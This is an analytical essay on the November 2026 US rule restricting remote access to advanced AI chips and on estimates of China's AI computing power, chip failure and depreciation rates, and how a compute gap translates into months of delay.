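The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It doesn't define renting as an export.

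| Situation | Who needs a licence | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chips going to a data centre that will serve such companies above the threshold | The exporter or other supplier | From 19 November 2026 |
| A data centre starts serving them with chips it already has | The owner, operator or whoever transfers the chips | Before the service starts |
| A data centre was already serving them | The data centre | By 17 February 2027 |
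| Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | The supplier, unless the buyer or its parent is based in the United States | From 19 November 2026 |

The February deadline is 90 days after the rule took effect. Data centres that miss it and continue the service "face future export restrictions". Some shipments already on their way have a 30-day allowance, which ends in the second half of December. According to Morrison Foerster, the public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

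The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, which equals about 760 H100s or 214 B300s. It applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one. The 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3 had a combined TPP of about 32 million, so a cluster of that size would need a licence.

Officials will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these don't pose the same security threat. Chinese companies could move their recommender systems abroad and use the chips freed at home for other AI models.

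The rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, and the bureau says the rule targets overseas data centres. It therefore appears not to cover American data centres that buy chips at home and rent them to Chinese customers. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can also build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

The Remote Access Security Act would extend export-control law to remote access itself, giving the government clearer authority. It had not become law by 4 December 2026, when Nanos and colleagues listed it as pending legislation.

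Enforcement may also depend on a dispute within the administration, because the Commerce Department now has to decide on the licences and may have opposed the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, McGuire called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end".

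Even so, suppliers reacted quickly. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects.

### Where Chinese companies can turn next

Companies can't stockpile rented access, but they can do more work before it ends. DeepSeek-V3's training run took less than two months, so a tenant with a large enough cluster could complete a similar run before 17 February and keep the model.

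A rush to buy the chips themselves is less likely. Chinese companies rent mainly because they can't legally buy the best chips, and the rule doesn't give them a new buying window like the one before the H20 ban. The 30-day allowance covers only shipments already under way.

Older chips are the more obvious substitute for rented computing power. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would replace nearly 60% of what ChinaTalk estimates China rents. The January rule in the Federal Register requires buyers of these chips to screen remote users, but Chinese companies could use the chips themselves without depending on a foreign provider.

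The decision is largely Beijing's. Its import limits probably held Chinese developers back less while they could rent better chips abroad, and will hold them back more if American officials refuse most of the new licences. Beijing might then release the H200s, at least for training, for which it has already been willing to allow some imports.

If it doesn't, more of the demand is likely to go to smugglers. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power tripled from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, and attributes part of that increase to the H20 ban. Cutting off rental could have a similar effect, although the new licence requirements in Southeast Asia should also make chips harder to divert. A shift from renting to smuggling would leave American officials with less control over the chips.

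## How much computing power China has and where it came from

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies probably had access to about 2.8 million H100e, or a seventh of the world's AI computing power. They held almost two-thirds of their computing power in China and rented the rest abroad. By the end of 2026, their total may be about 4.6 million H100e. These figures are rough, mainly because little is known about smuggling and rental.

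### Adding up the routes

In April 2026 ChinaTalk added together every route by which Chinese companies get AI chips.

| Route | H100e | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
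| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

Huawei made more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power. Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, came next with 470,000 chips, but they are so weak that they add only about 70,000 H100e. These figures assume the chips perform as specified. If Huawei's 910C performs at 60% of an H100, as DeepSeek's researchers found, the total falls by about 110,000 H100e. The total also doesn't subtract chips that have failed.

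The total's range comes from adding the four low ends and the four high ends separately. The true total would be at either extreme only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, a 90% range would be narrower, roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

That assumes the rental range is right, which it may not be. King calculates that Chinese companies could be renting anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100e, but considers the low end more likely. The total would be about 2.5 million H100e at the low end and nearly 11 million at the high end, where rented computing power would exceed all other sources combined.

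### Two cross-checks

In a second ChinaTalk article, a different author also reached 2.8 million, by estimating how many chips Chinese AI systems would need for the work they do. The two authors compared results only after they had finished.

The demand estimate begins with inference. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation and surveillance would need about 237,000 H100e running without a break. Inference chips are busy perhaps 55% of the time, so China would need 431,000 of them. Training takes another 298 million H100e-hours a year. The author built up that figure from DeepSeek-V3's reported training run, which he increased by half because he suspected underreporting. A training chip that works for four months a year at 80% utilization provides 2,336 hours, so training needs about 128,000 H100e. Finally, the estimate assumes that only 20% of all the chips China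 has acquired are in service at any moment:

(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 298 million ÷ 2,336) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The agreement between the two articles is not very reassuring, because the 20% is largely a guess. At 10% the answer would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The last step also seems to count idle time twice, because the 20% and the 2,336 hours both allow for training chips that sit idle between runs.

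Chinese companies are so short of chips that it is also hard to see why four-fifths of them would be out of service. If half were in service, the same work would need only 1.1 million H100e, far fewer than ChinaTalk counted inside China. Either Chinese companies do much more with AI than the estimate assumes, or many of their chips are idle. The workloads are also uncertain, and the author was least confident in his figure of 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial systems.

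An official Chinese figure may be a better check. China had 1.59 million petaflops of "intelligent computing power" at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), which cites the country's National Data Administration. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The article doesn't give the bit length of the operations. The total equals about 800,000 H100e if they are 8-bit, or 1.6 million if they are 16-bit, because an H100 runs 16-bit operations half as fast.

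ChinaTalk estimates that there are 1.8 million chips inside China, excluding rentals. The 16-bit reading is quite close to that, and would be closer if officials missed some of the smuggled chips. If the 8-bit reading is right, ChinaTalk's estimate is more than twice the actual number.

### Why other estimates put China's share at 5%

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of the gap between this share and the estimate of a seventh comes from what each one includes. Epoch AI counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought, and omits smuggled and rented ones. ChinaTalk's figures give nearly the same share when limited to the same chips. The table adds the missing categories one at a time, using Epoch AI's world total of 20 million H100e.

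| Chips included | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Plus chips from other Chinese companies | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

The 14% share best measures how much AI work Chinese companies can do today, and the 9% share best measures what they would keep if foreign governments cut off rentals. For comparison, Google alone owns about 25%, and the five largest American cloud and internet companies together own more than 70%. These five companies rent out much of their computing power, including some to Chinese customers.

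China's stock of AI computing power was growing, but its share of the world total was falling because the rest of the world's stock was growing faster. After the H20 ban in April 2025, Chinese companies had to rely mostly on Huawei for new legal chips, while the rest of the world bought Nvidia's much faster Blackwell generation. McGuire calculated that Huawei's output would provide only 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. His assumptions were deliberately generous to Huawei and included production of four million chips in 2027.

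China seems to have enough buildings and electricity for its AI chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts its data centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. That is an American lead of a little over two to one, far smaller than the American lead in chips. Many of China's data centres do ordinary computing, and published estimates of their capacity differ by a factor of 15. But at the H100's power consumption, all the AI chips in China at the end of 2025 would have needed less than 3 gigawatts. Weaker chips use more power for the same work, so the true figure is higher, though probably still well below 24.

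### Newer totals

In October 2026, IFP published a larger estimate, putting China's total at 4.6 million H100e, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Of the 4.6 million, which is the figure for the end of 2026, 24% (about 1.1 million) is rented abroad and 22% (about 1 million) is smuggled, according to 정 (2026) in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*. Together, these shares are in line with Grunewald's "almost half".

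The remaining 2.5 million would be legal imports and Chinese-made chips, which other estimates roughly support. ChinaTalk counted 1.36 million H100e from those two sources in April. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of 870,000 for Huawei's 2026 production and about 90,000 for licensed H200s gives 2.3 million, and smaller Chinese chipmakers could supply much of the rest.

China's dependence on Nvidia is about 57%, including the Nvidia chips it bought legally. News coverage has used the 46% figure, which leaves those chips out.

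Even with 4.6 million H100e, China would have access to at most 11% of the world's AI computing power, down from 14% a year earlier. This estimate relies on Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei's 2026 output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's, which implies that Nvidia alone will add more than 21 million H100e. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites a lower IFP figure for American production, 6.89 million B300-equivalents. One B300 equals about 2.4 H100s at 8-bit precision, so China's share would be nearly 13% using that figure.

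Demand is growing faster than this supply. ChinaTalk calculated that China would need around 5 million H100e by the end of 2026 if its inference use doubled, and 11 million if it grew fivefold, the recent yearly rate worldwide. A total of 4.6 million wouldn't quite support a doubling. Better algorithms can get more work out of each chip, but a gap this large would help explain why unofficial prices rose so much.

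### The share from stockpiles and lagging hardware

Very little of China's total computing power comes from finished chips that buyers rushed to get before a ban. The rush before the H20 ban added a little over 20,000 H100e, less than 1% of the 2.8 million total. Ordinary legal sales of deliberately weakened chips added about 400,000 H100e, or 14%. Huawei's chips added 700,000 H100e, or 25%, and most of them probably contained stockpiled foreign dies and memory.

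Legal lagging hardware and stockpiled parts together supplied at most 39% of the computing power available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025, and at most 61% of the computing power physically in China. The actual shares could be lower because Huawei may have used some Chinese dies.

The estimate of China's computing power changes a lot if chips are weighted by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 by arithmetic speed but 1.19 by bandwidth (4,000 gigabytes per second divided by 3,350). The table applies the same calculation to the other main chips. Smuggled and rented chips keep their original values because newer Nvidia chips have improved on the H100 by about as much in bandwidth as in 8-bit arithmetic. AMD's chips and those of the smaller Chinese companies also keep their original values because comparable data is lacking.

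| Source | H100e by arithmetic | Share | H100s by bandwidth | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 224,000 | 8% | 1.79 million | 38% |
| Other weakened chips on legal sale | 176,000 | 6% | 210,000 | 4% |
| A100 and AMD's MI250X | 63,000 | 2% | 119,000 | 3% |
| Huawei | 701,000 | 25% | 908,000 | 19% |
| Other Chinese companies | 204,000 | 7% | 204,000 | 4% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 16% | 452,000 | 10% |
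| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 36% | 1.03 million | 22% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 100% | 4.7 million | 100% |

Measured by bandwidth, the H20 is China's largest source of computing power, well ahead of all the computing power China rents. Weakened chips and Huawei's chips together make up 62% of the total by bandwidth, compared with 39% by arithmetic. The H20's true value for inference is somewhere between the arithmetic and bandwidth columns, while the arithmetic column is the better guide for training.

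Both routes became less important in 2026. Together they had contributed about 1.5 million H100e, including that year's licensed H200s and the 910Cs that Huawei made with stockpiled or smuggled memory. That is about a third of IFP's figure of 4.6 million. Most of the year's other growth came from smuggling and from newer Huawei chips with Chinese parts.

### A forecast for 2026 and what happened

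Grunewald's central estimate of the computing power China would acquire in 2026, not counting rentals, was 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. At 8-bit precision, 320,000 B300s equal about 770,000 H100e. He expected licensed H200s to supply about 60% of the total.

| Source | Forecast, H100e | Later estimates, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 460,000 | 40,000 to 89,000 |
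| Ascend chips made in China | 190,000 | 150,000 to 870,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made abroad through front companies | 115,000 | 350,000 to 620,000 |

The low end of the H200 range is Grunewald's own November estimate, and the high end is inferred from Nvidia's sales. Even the high end is less than a fifth of the forecast.

The other later estimates are much less certain. The low end for Ascends is IFP's estimate, and the high end is Epoch AI's estimate, which includes chips with foreign memory. The low end for smuggling is IFP's total for the end of 2026 minus Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025. The high end is based on the suspicious server trade that Nanos and colleagues identified.

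The forecast was furthest off for H200 imports, because they needed Beijing's approval as well as an American licence. They had looked the easiest to predict, since Washington had published its rule, Nvidia had hundreds of thousands of the chips in stock, and Chinese companies wanted them. When either of two governments can stop a trade, the most likely outcomes are a great many chips or almost none, and a single central estimate doesn't show this. The outcome can also change quickly. Imports would rise from a fifth of the forecast to one and a half times the forecast if, before the end of December, Beijing released the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong.

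Grunewald's forecast of the total, 770,000 H100e, did better. The later estimates add up to between 540,000 and 1.6 million, so the true figure could be twice as high as the forecast. When one route falls short, buyers can turn to another, as they seem to have done with smuggling after the H20 ban. Huawei's output was also higher than forecast, but that was a separate error that happened to offset others.

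IFP's forecast of 8.8 million H100e for the end of 2027 depends heavily on rented computing power growing from 1 million to 2.8 million H100e. IFP made the forecast before the November US rule on remote access, and some of the planned growth has already stopped. DAMAC, an Emirati company that has reportedly supplied Alibaba with Nvidia computing power, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect, according to 정. The United States also plans to increase its export control officers abroad from 8 in 2025 to 20 by the end of 2026, and to 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress funds them.

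If rental stays at 1 million H100e and nothing else changes, China would have 7 million H100e at the end of 2027, still about 50% more than a year earlier. Releasing the chips in Hong Kong would make up for a third of the lost growth.

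## How a stock of chips loses value as newer ones arrive

A stock of chips loses value because some chips fail, the rest use more electricity per operation than newer models, and the rival's fleet keeps growing. Over a year or two, the rival's growth matters far more than the other two factors. A total like China's 2.8 million H100e doesn't account for these losses, since it counts an old chip at the value it had when it was new.

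### How often chips fail

A widely quoted failure rate for AI chips is 9% a year, which Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* traces to a Meta study of Llama. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s. That rate equals about 17 interruptions a year for every 100 chips. The 9% figure probably counts only those caused by a GPU or its memory.

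Most interruptions don't destroy a chip. *Leto* (2026) separates failures that need a reset, repair or replacement from those after which training can resume on the same hardware. For example, a contained memory error can crash a program, but the GPU can then run it again. The rates below, converted to yearly figures per GPU, vary mostly because they measure different things.

| Fleet | What the figure counts | Yearly rate per GPU |
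|---|---|---|
| Meta, up to 16,384 H100s | All unexpected interruptions | 17% |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions from GPU processors or memory | 3% |
| 504 B200s, 55 days | GPUs that dropped out of the system | 2.6% |
| 128 V100s, one year | GPUs that needed replacing | 0.8% |

The second row comes from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) and assumes eight GPUs per server. The B200 figure is based on only two events.

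Only the last row counts GPUs that failed permanently. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) followed a cluster of V100s, a model Nvidia released in 2017. Fifty of its 58 incidents needed only a restart or similar fix. The other eight destroyed five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. One GPU failure is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true rate could easily be above 4%.

A permanent loss of 1% to 5% a year therefore seems reasonable for a well-maintained fleet. At 5%, about 77% of the chips would still work after five years. Newer chips may fail more often. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as A100s, possibly because H100s have more memory.

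Temporary failures also reduce a stock's usable capacity, because the owner needs spare chips to cover those out of service. Cui (2025) estimated in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* that large systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity for this. Unlike the loss from dead chips, this loss doesn't build up from year to year.

### Repairs without Nvidia

Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). In other countries, it usually replaces defective GPUs during the warranty period, normally three years. Hardware in IBM's AI clusters failed at a rate of 2% to 5% a month, and many failures needed repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026).

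About a dozen Chinese companies now offer repairs instead. One fixes up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and charges $1,400 to $2,800 for each, or 5% to 9% of the price of a $30,000 chip. Another fixes up to 200 a month. An Nvidia spokesperson called using restricted products without approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Demand for repairs suggests many owners have found it worthwhile anyway.

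Repair companies may not be able to keep up, though. Industry sources told BNN Bloomberg that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, so 20% to 50% of an older fleet would need repair each year. ChinaTalk's counts imply that China had roughly 800,000 restricted Nvidia chips at the end of 2025. Even at the 20% rate, about 160,000 of them would need repair each year, while a dozen companies each fixing 500 a month could handle only 72,000.

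This comparison suggests that an unsupported fleet could lose around 10% of its chips a year, twice the upper figure for a well-maintained one. At that rate, about 59% would be left after five years. The comparison is rough, because many of the chips are fairly new and large companies may do their own repairs.

### How quickly newer chips improve

A working chip also loses value because newer ones do more for the same money and electricity. This table projects the long-run trends that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

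| Measure | Growth per year | Advantage of a chip 2 years newer | Advantage of a chip 4 years newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 2.6× | 6.9× |
| 16-bit speed per watt | 55% | 2.4× | 5.8× |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0× | 3.9× |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 1.5× | 2.3× |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 8% | 1.2× | 1.4× |

On these trends, a chip two generations old has 38% of the newest chip's 16-bit speed and about half its speed per dollar. Two generations now take about two years, whereas the two from the A100 to the B200 took four.

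The B200 has 7.2 times the A100's 16-bit speed, close to the trend, according to specifications listed by Blablová and Rahman. But it does only 2.9 times as much work per watt, half of what the trend predicts. Part of the long-run trend came from a one-time gain in 2017, when Nvidia added circuits designed for the matrix arithmetic that AI uses. Nvidia has since made its chips faster partly by increasing their power draw, from 400 watts for the A100 to 1,000 for the B200.

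Matching one B200 therefore takes about seven A100s, which together draw 2.9 kilowatts. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, their electricity costs about $1,650 a year more than the B200's, or perhaps twice that with cooling and other equipment. That is far less than the price of a new chip, so an owner with spare power has good reason to keep the A100s.

An owner without spare power could use the same 2.9 kilowatts to run nearly three B200s, so keeping the A100s would mean giving up almost two-thirds of the possible output. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that older chips can become uneconomical to run for this reason, well before they fail. Chinese owners are less likely to face this choice, since China has far more data-centre capacity than its AI chips need.

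Many AI chips work for much longer than the two or three years that critics quoted by Gulf News call their realistic lifespan, though that estimate may be true of how long a chip takes to earn back its cost. Google has said that its eight-year-old AI chips were running at full utilization, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, according to Goedecke.

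Resale prices also depend on what else a buyer can get. Gil Luria, a financial analyst, told Gulf News that AI chips lose 85% to 90% of their market value within three to four years. In China, however, the unofficial price of H200 servers tripled in the year to October 2026, when the chip was already two years old.

### When the rival's fleet keeps growing

Suppose a country stockpiles chips and then can't add any more. Its computing power relative to its rival's after t years is:

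relative stock = initial ratio × (1 − f)^t ÷ G^t

Here f is the share of chips that fail permanently each year, and G is the factor by which the rival's fleet grows each year. If the two sides start with equal fleets, the initial ratio is 1.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so G = 4. Compared with a rival growing at that rate, a fixed stock of chips falls to a quarter of its initial relative size in one year and a sixteenth in two, even if no chips fail. If the rival weren't growing, 75% of the remaining chips would have to fail each year to cause the same relative decline.

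For example, Chinese companies had bought H800s equal to 116,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) by the time sales ended in October 2023. At the end of that year, OpenAI was using about 103,000 H100e, so the H800s had 1.13 times as much computing power as OpenAI's whole fleet. OpenAI's fleet then grew to 386,000 H100e in 2024 and 1.74 million in 2025, so the ratio fell to 0.30 and then to 0.07, assuming no H800s failed. If 5% had failed each year, the 2025 ratio would have been 0.06.

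OpenAI was growing unusually fast, so the next table also includes slower growth rates. The last two columns show the results if 10% of chips fail each year.

| G | What grew at this rate | After 1 year, no failures | After 2 years, no failures | After 1 year, 10% fail | After 2 years, 10% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | OpenAI's computing power, 2024 and 2025 | 25% | 6% | 23% | 5% |
| 3.3 | World AI computing capacity since 2022 | 30% | 9% | 27% | 7% |
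| 3 | World stock of AI computing power, 2025 | 33% | 11% | 30% | 9% |
| 2.5 | Computing power sold per quarter since 2024 | 40% | 16% | 36% | 13% |

The world figures also come from Epoch AI. The lowest growth rate, from its *Data Insights*, is for sales rather than a stock, but a stock eventually grows as fast as sales do if sales growth stays steady. Even at this lowest rate, a stockpile loses 60% of its relative size in a year.

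OpenAI's compute spending may not keep quadrupling. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's spending has been growing faster, about fourfold a year.

G already includes improvements in chips, because the H100e counts a faster chip as more computing power, so subtracting those improvements from the stockpile would count them twice. A stockpile loses relative value mainly because the rival can keep buying chips. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, the computing power of OpenAI's fleet rose 17-fold, while its power capacity rose from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, a factor of 9.5. Better chips therefore contributed a factor of about 1.8, and the rest came from running more hardware.

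When a country is still adding chips, its growth factor replaces 1 − f. China's total may have grown from 2.8 million to 4.6 million H100e in 2026, a factor of about 1.6. If a rival had tripled its fleet over the same period, China's total relative to the rival's would have fallen to 55% of its starting level, compared with 33% if China had added no chips.

### What older chips can still do

The formula shows how a stock shrinks relative to a rival's, but the chips can still do as much work as before. Whether that work is useful depends on the task.

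| Task | Main limit | Where older or weaker chips fit |
|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Arithmetic speed and links between chips | Usable in large numbers, with more interruptions |
| Reinforcement learning | Memory bandwidth for attempts, arithmetic for updates | Good for generating attempts |
| Experiments | Total arithmetic, since each test needs few chips | Good for small tests |
| Inference: reading the prompt | Arithmetic speed | Weak if prompts are long |
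| Inference: writing the answer | Memory bandwidth, and links if the model is spread over many chips | Good if their memory is fast |

Developers keep using chips for large training runs well after Nvidia releases newer ones. Epoch AI studied five modern designs and measured the time from each chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that was among the ten largest at the time. The median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. The H800 came out in early 2023, so the median would put its last such model around the start of 2027. Chinese developers may use it for longer because they have fewer alternatives.

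Large training runs need fast links between chips because the chips must regularly combine their results, and they sit idle when the links are slow. Failures also cause idle time, because in a conventional run one failed GPU stops all the others, and they restart from the last saved copy of the model. Meta still spent 95% to 97% of the time on useful training with about 32,000 GPUs.

Salpekar and colleagues expected a training run on 100,000 GPUs to fail every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to recover, leaving only 44% of the time for training. They divided the GPUs into groups that each hold a copy of the model, so the other groups can continue while one restarts. This raised the share of time available for training to 80%.

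Chip failures make it harder to replace strong chips with a larger number of weak ones. It would take about 100,000 H20s to match the peak arithmetic speed of 15,000 H100s. If the two chips fail equally often, the H20 cluster would have nearly seven times as many failures. Meta has published its method for handling them, so Chinese developers could use something similar, but they would still lose more time than with the smaller cluster.

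Experiments are a better use for old chips. Developers test most ideas on small models before a final run. At the per-chip interruption rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a test on 64 chips would be interrupted about once a month, compared with every three hours for the full cluster. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A developer can move this work to A100s and save its best chips for the final run.

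In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Generating the attempts is inference, and it takes much of the computing. Separate groups of chips can do it, since they only need to send back their results and occasionally receive an updated model. IFP warned in 2025 that this reliance on inference had made inference chips such as the H20 important for developing advanced models. Developers also use such chips to generate synthetic training data.

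### Why the H20 suits inference

The H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference because of its faster memory, according to IFP. At peak speed, an H20 can perform 74 operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, while an H100 can perform 591. Generating one token for one user takes only about two operations per byte of the model, a multiplication and an addition. Both chips therefore spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, which the H20 reads faster.

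When several users share each reading of the model, the chip does two operations per byte for each user. In this simplified case, the H20 stays ahead up to about 44 users. Beyond that, the H100's faster arithmetic gives it a growing lead, up to 6.7-fold. Long prompts also help the H100, but long conversations help the H20 because the chip must read each user's stored conversation from memory as well as the model.

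Even much older chips can do inference. *DumpsterCluster* describes serving a model with 70 billion parameters on V100s that cost $60 each. Such a model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it needs at least five of the larger, 32-gigabyte V100s.

Running a model on old chips can cost much more than running it on new ones. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs H200* compares the H200 with racks of 72 linked B300-generation chips. The H200 costs 6 to 10 times as much per token, depending on how quickly each user gets an answer. That is above the fivefold maximum that IFP estimated in 2025.

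Memory bandwidth alone can't explain a gap of that size. New racks connect many more chips at high speed and can fit larger models into their combined memory, which lets them divide the work more efficiently. The new chips' 4-bit arithmetic may also contribute to the gap.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li tried to include these advantages in a worldwide estimate. The world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A fixed stock of chips would therefore have seen its share of world capacity fall to 22% of its starting value for running agents, compared with 38% for arithmetic. The H20 can still write answers well, but its value for running agents is probably falling faster than its bandwidth suggests.

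### Making up for weak chips with electricity

A country with cheap electricity can make up for inefficient chips by running more of them. Huawei does this at its Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Ascend chips there provide 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) using 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. OpenAI's fleet used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e at the end of 2025.

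At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra kilowatt costs roughly $900 a year per H100e, or about $70 million for the whole site. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion to build and equip, so the extra electricity costs only about 1% of that each year. The hardware is a much larger expense than the electricity. The site cost $79,000 per H100e, while B300s cost around $23,000 per H100e, excluding servers and buildings.

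Expanding the site may be even less efficient. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will add 60,000 H100e by early 2028, requiring another 181 megawatts and $6.9 billion, or about 3 kilowatts and $115,000 per added H100e.

Larger clusters of Chinese chips can still do demanding work. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the technology company Meituan's claim that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators.

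But a country can't use cheap electricity to replace chips it doesn't have. Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Matching Colossus 2 would take 14 sites like Horinger and cost around $90 billion. The sites would need about 2.4 gigawatts, a tenth of China's existing data-centre capacity, and Ascend chips equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, more than Huawei's estimated production for 2026.

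## Turning a computing gap into months of delay

A country with a sixth of its rival's computing power can usually build the same AI models later, once better chips have increased its computing power and better algorithms have reduced the amount needed. A simple formula gives a wait of about seven months for China's position at the end of 2025, and a million extra H200s would have shortened it by about one month. Both figures depend heavily on how fast algorithms improve and on how many of a country's chips a single developer can use.

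### Why followers catch up and leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, split the training of a model into two steps. A developer first turns money into computing:

b = f_h(i)

Here i is the number of dollars spent, b is the number of operations they buy, and f_h is the price performance of the hardware. The developer then turns those operations into a model:

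p = f_a(b)

The model's performance, p, is a direct measure such as its error rate on a test, and f_a is the efficiency of the algorithms. Putting one equation inside the other gives performance as a function of spending:

p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

Chips and algorithms both improve, so f_c rises over time. As it rises, a given level of performance costs less each year (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys a better model each year (the performance effect).

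Suppose a large company, a mid-sized one and a hobbyist all keep their budgets fixed. The large company is the first to train a model with some new ability. A few years later the mid-sized company can afford to do the same, and eventually so can the hobbyist. By then the large company's budget buys a much better model, so the others have only matched its earlier one.

Pilz and colleagues write that the gap closes if performance reaches a ceiling and widens if the leader's budget grows faster than everyone else's. Performance reached a ceiling in reading handwritten digits, where programs have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. OpenAI's spending on training grew from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to, reportedly, up to $100 million for GPT-4.

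### A formula for the lag

Their curves have no numbers, but a few more assumptions give a lag in months. The first is that a model's capability depends only on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The others are that the leader has R times as much compute as its rival, that both use the same algorithms, and that effective compute on both sides grows by a factor of g each year.

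When the leader reaches a new level, the rival has 1/R of the effective compute it needs. After L years the rival's effective compute has grown by a factor of g^L, so it arrives when g^L = R. Solving for L gives:

L = ln R ÷ ln g

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100e out of roughly 20 million worldwide. That leaves about 17.2 million for everyone else, so R is about 6.1. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's has, and algorithms improve sixfold a year, g is 4 × 6 = 24. The lag is then ln R ÷ ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives 1.82 ÷ 3.18 = 0.57 years, or about seven months.

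This is an illustration, not a measurement, and the table shows how the delay changes with the inputs. The last column leaves out algorithmic progress, so the rival can close the gap only by adding physical compute.

| China's compute | R | Lag if g = 24 | Lag if g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million H100e | 6.1 | 6.9 months | 15.7 months |
| With one million more H200s | 4.5 | 5.7 months | 13.1 months |
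| Low end of ChinaTalk's range, 1.8 million | 10.1 | 8.7 months | 20.0 months |
| High end, 4.8 million | 3.2 | 4.4 months | 10.0 months |

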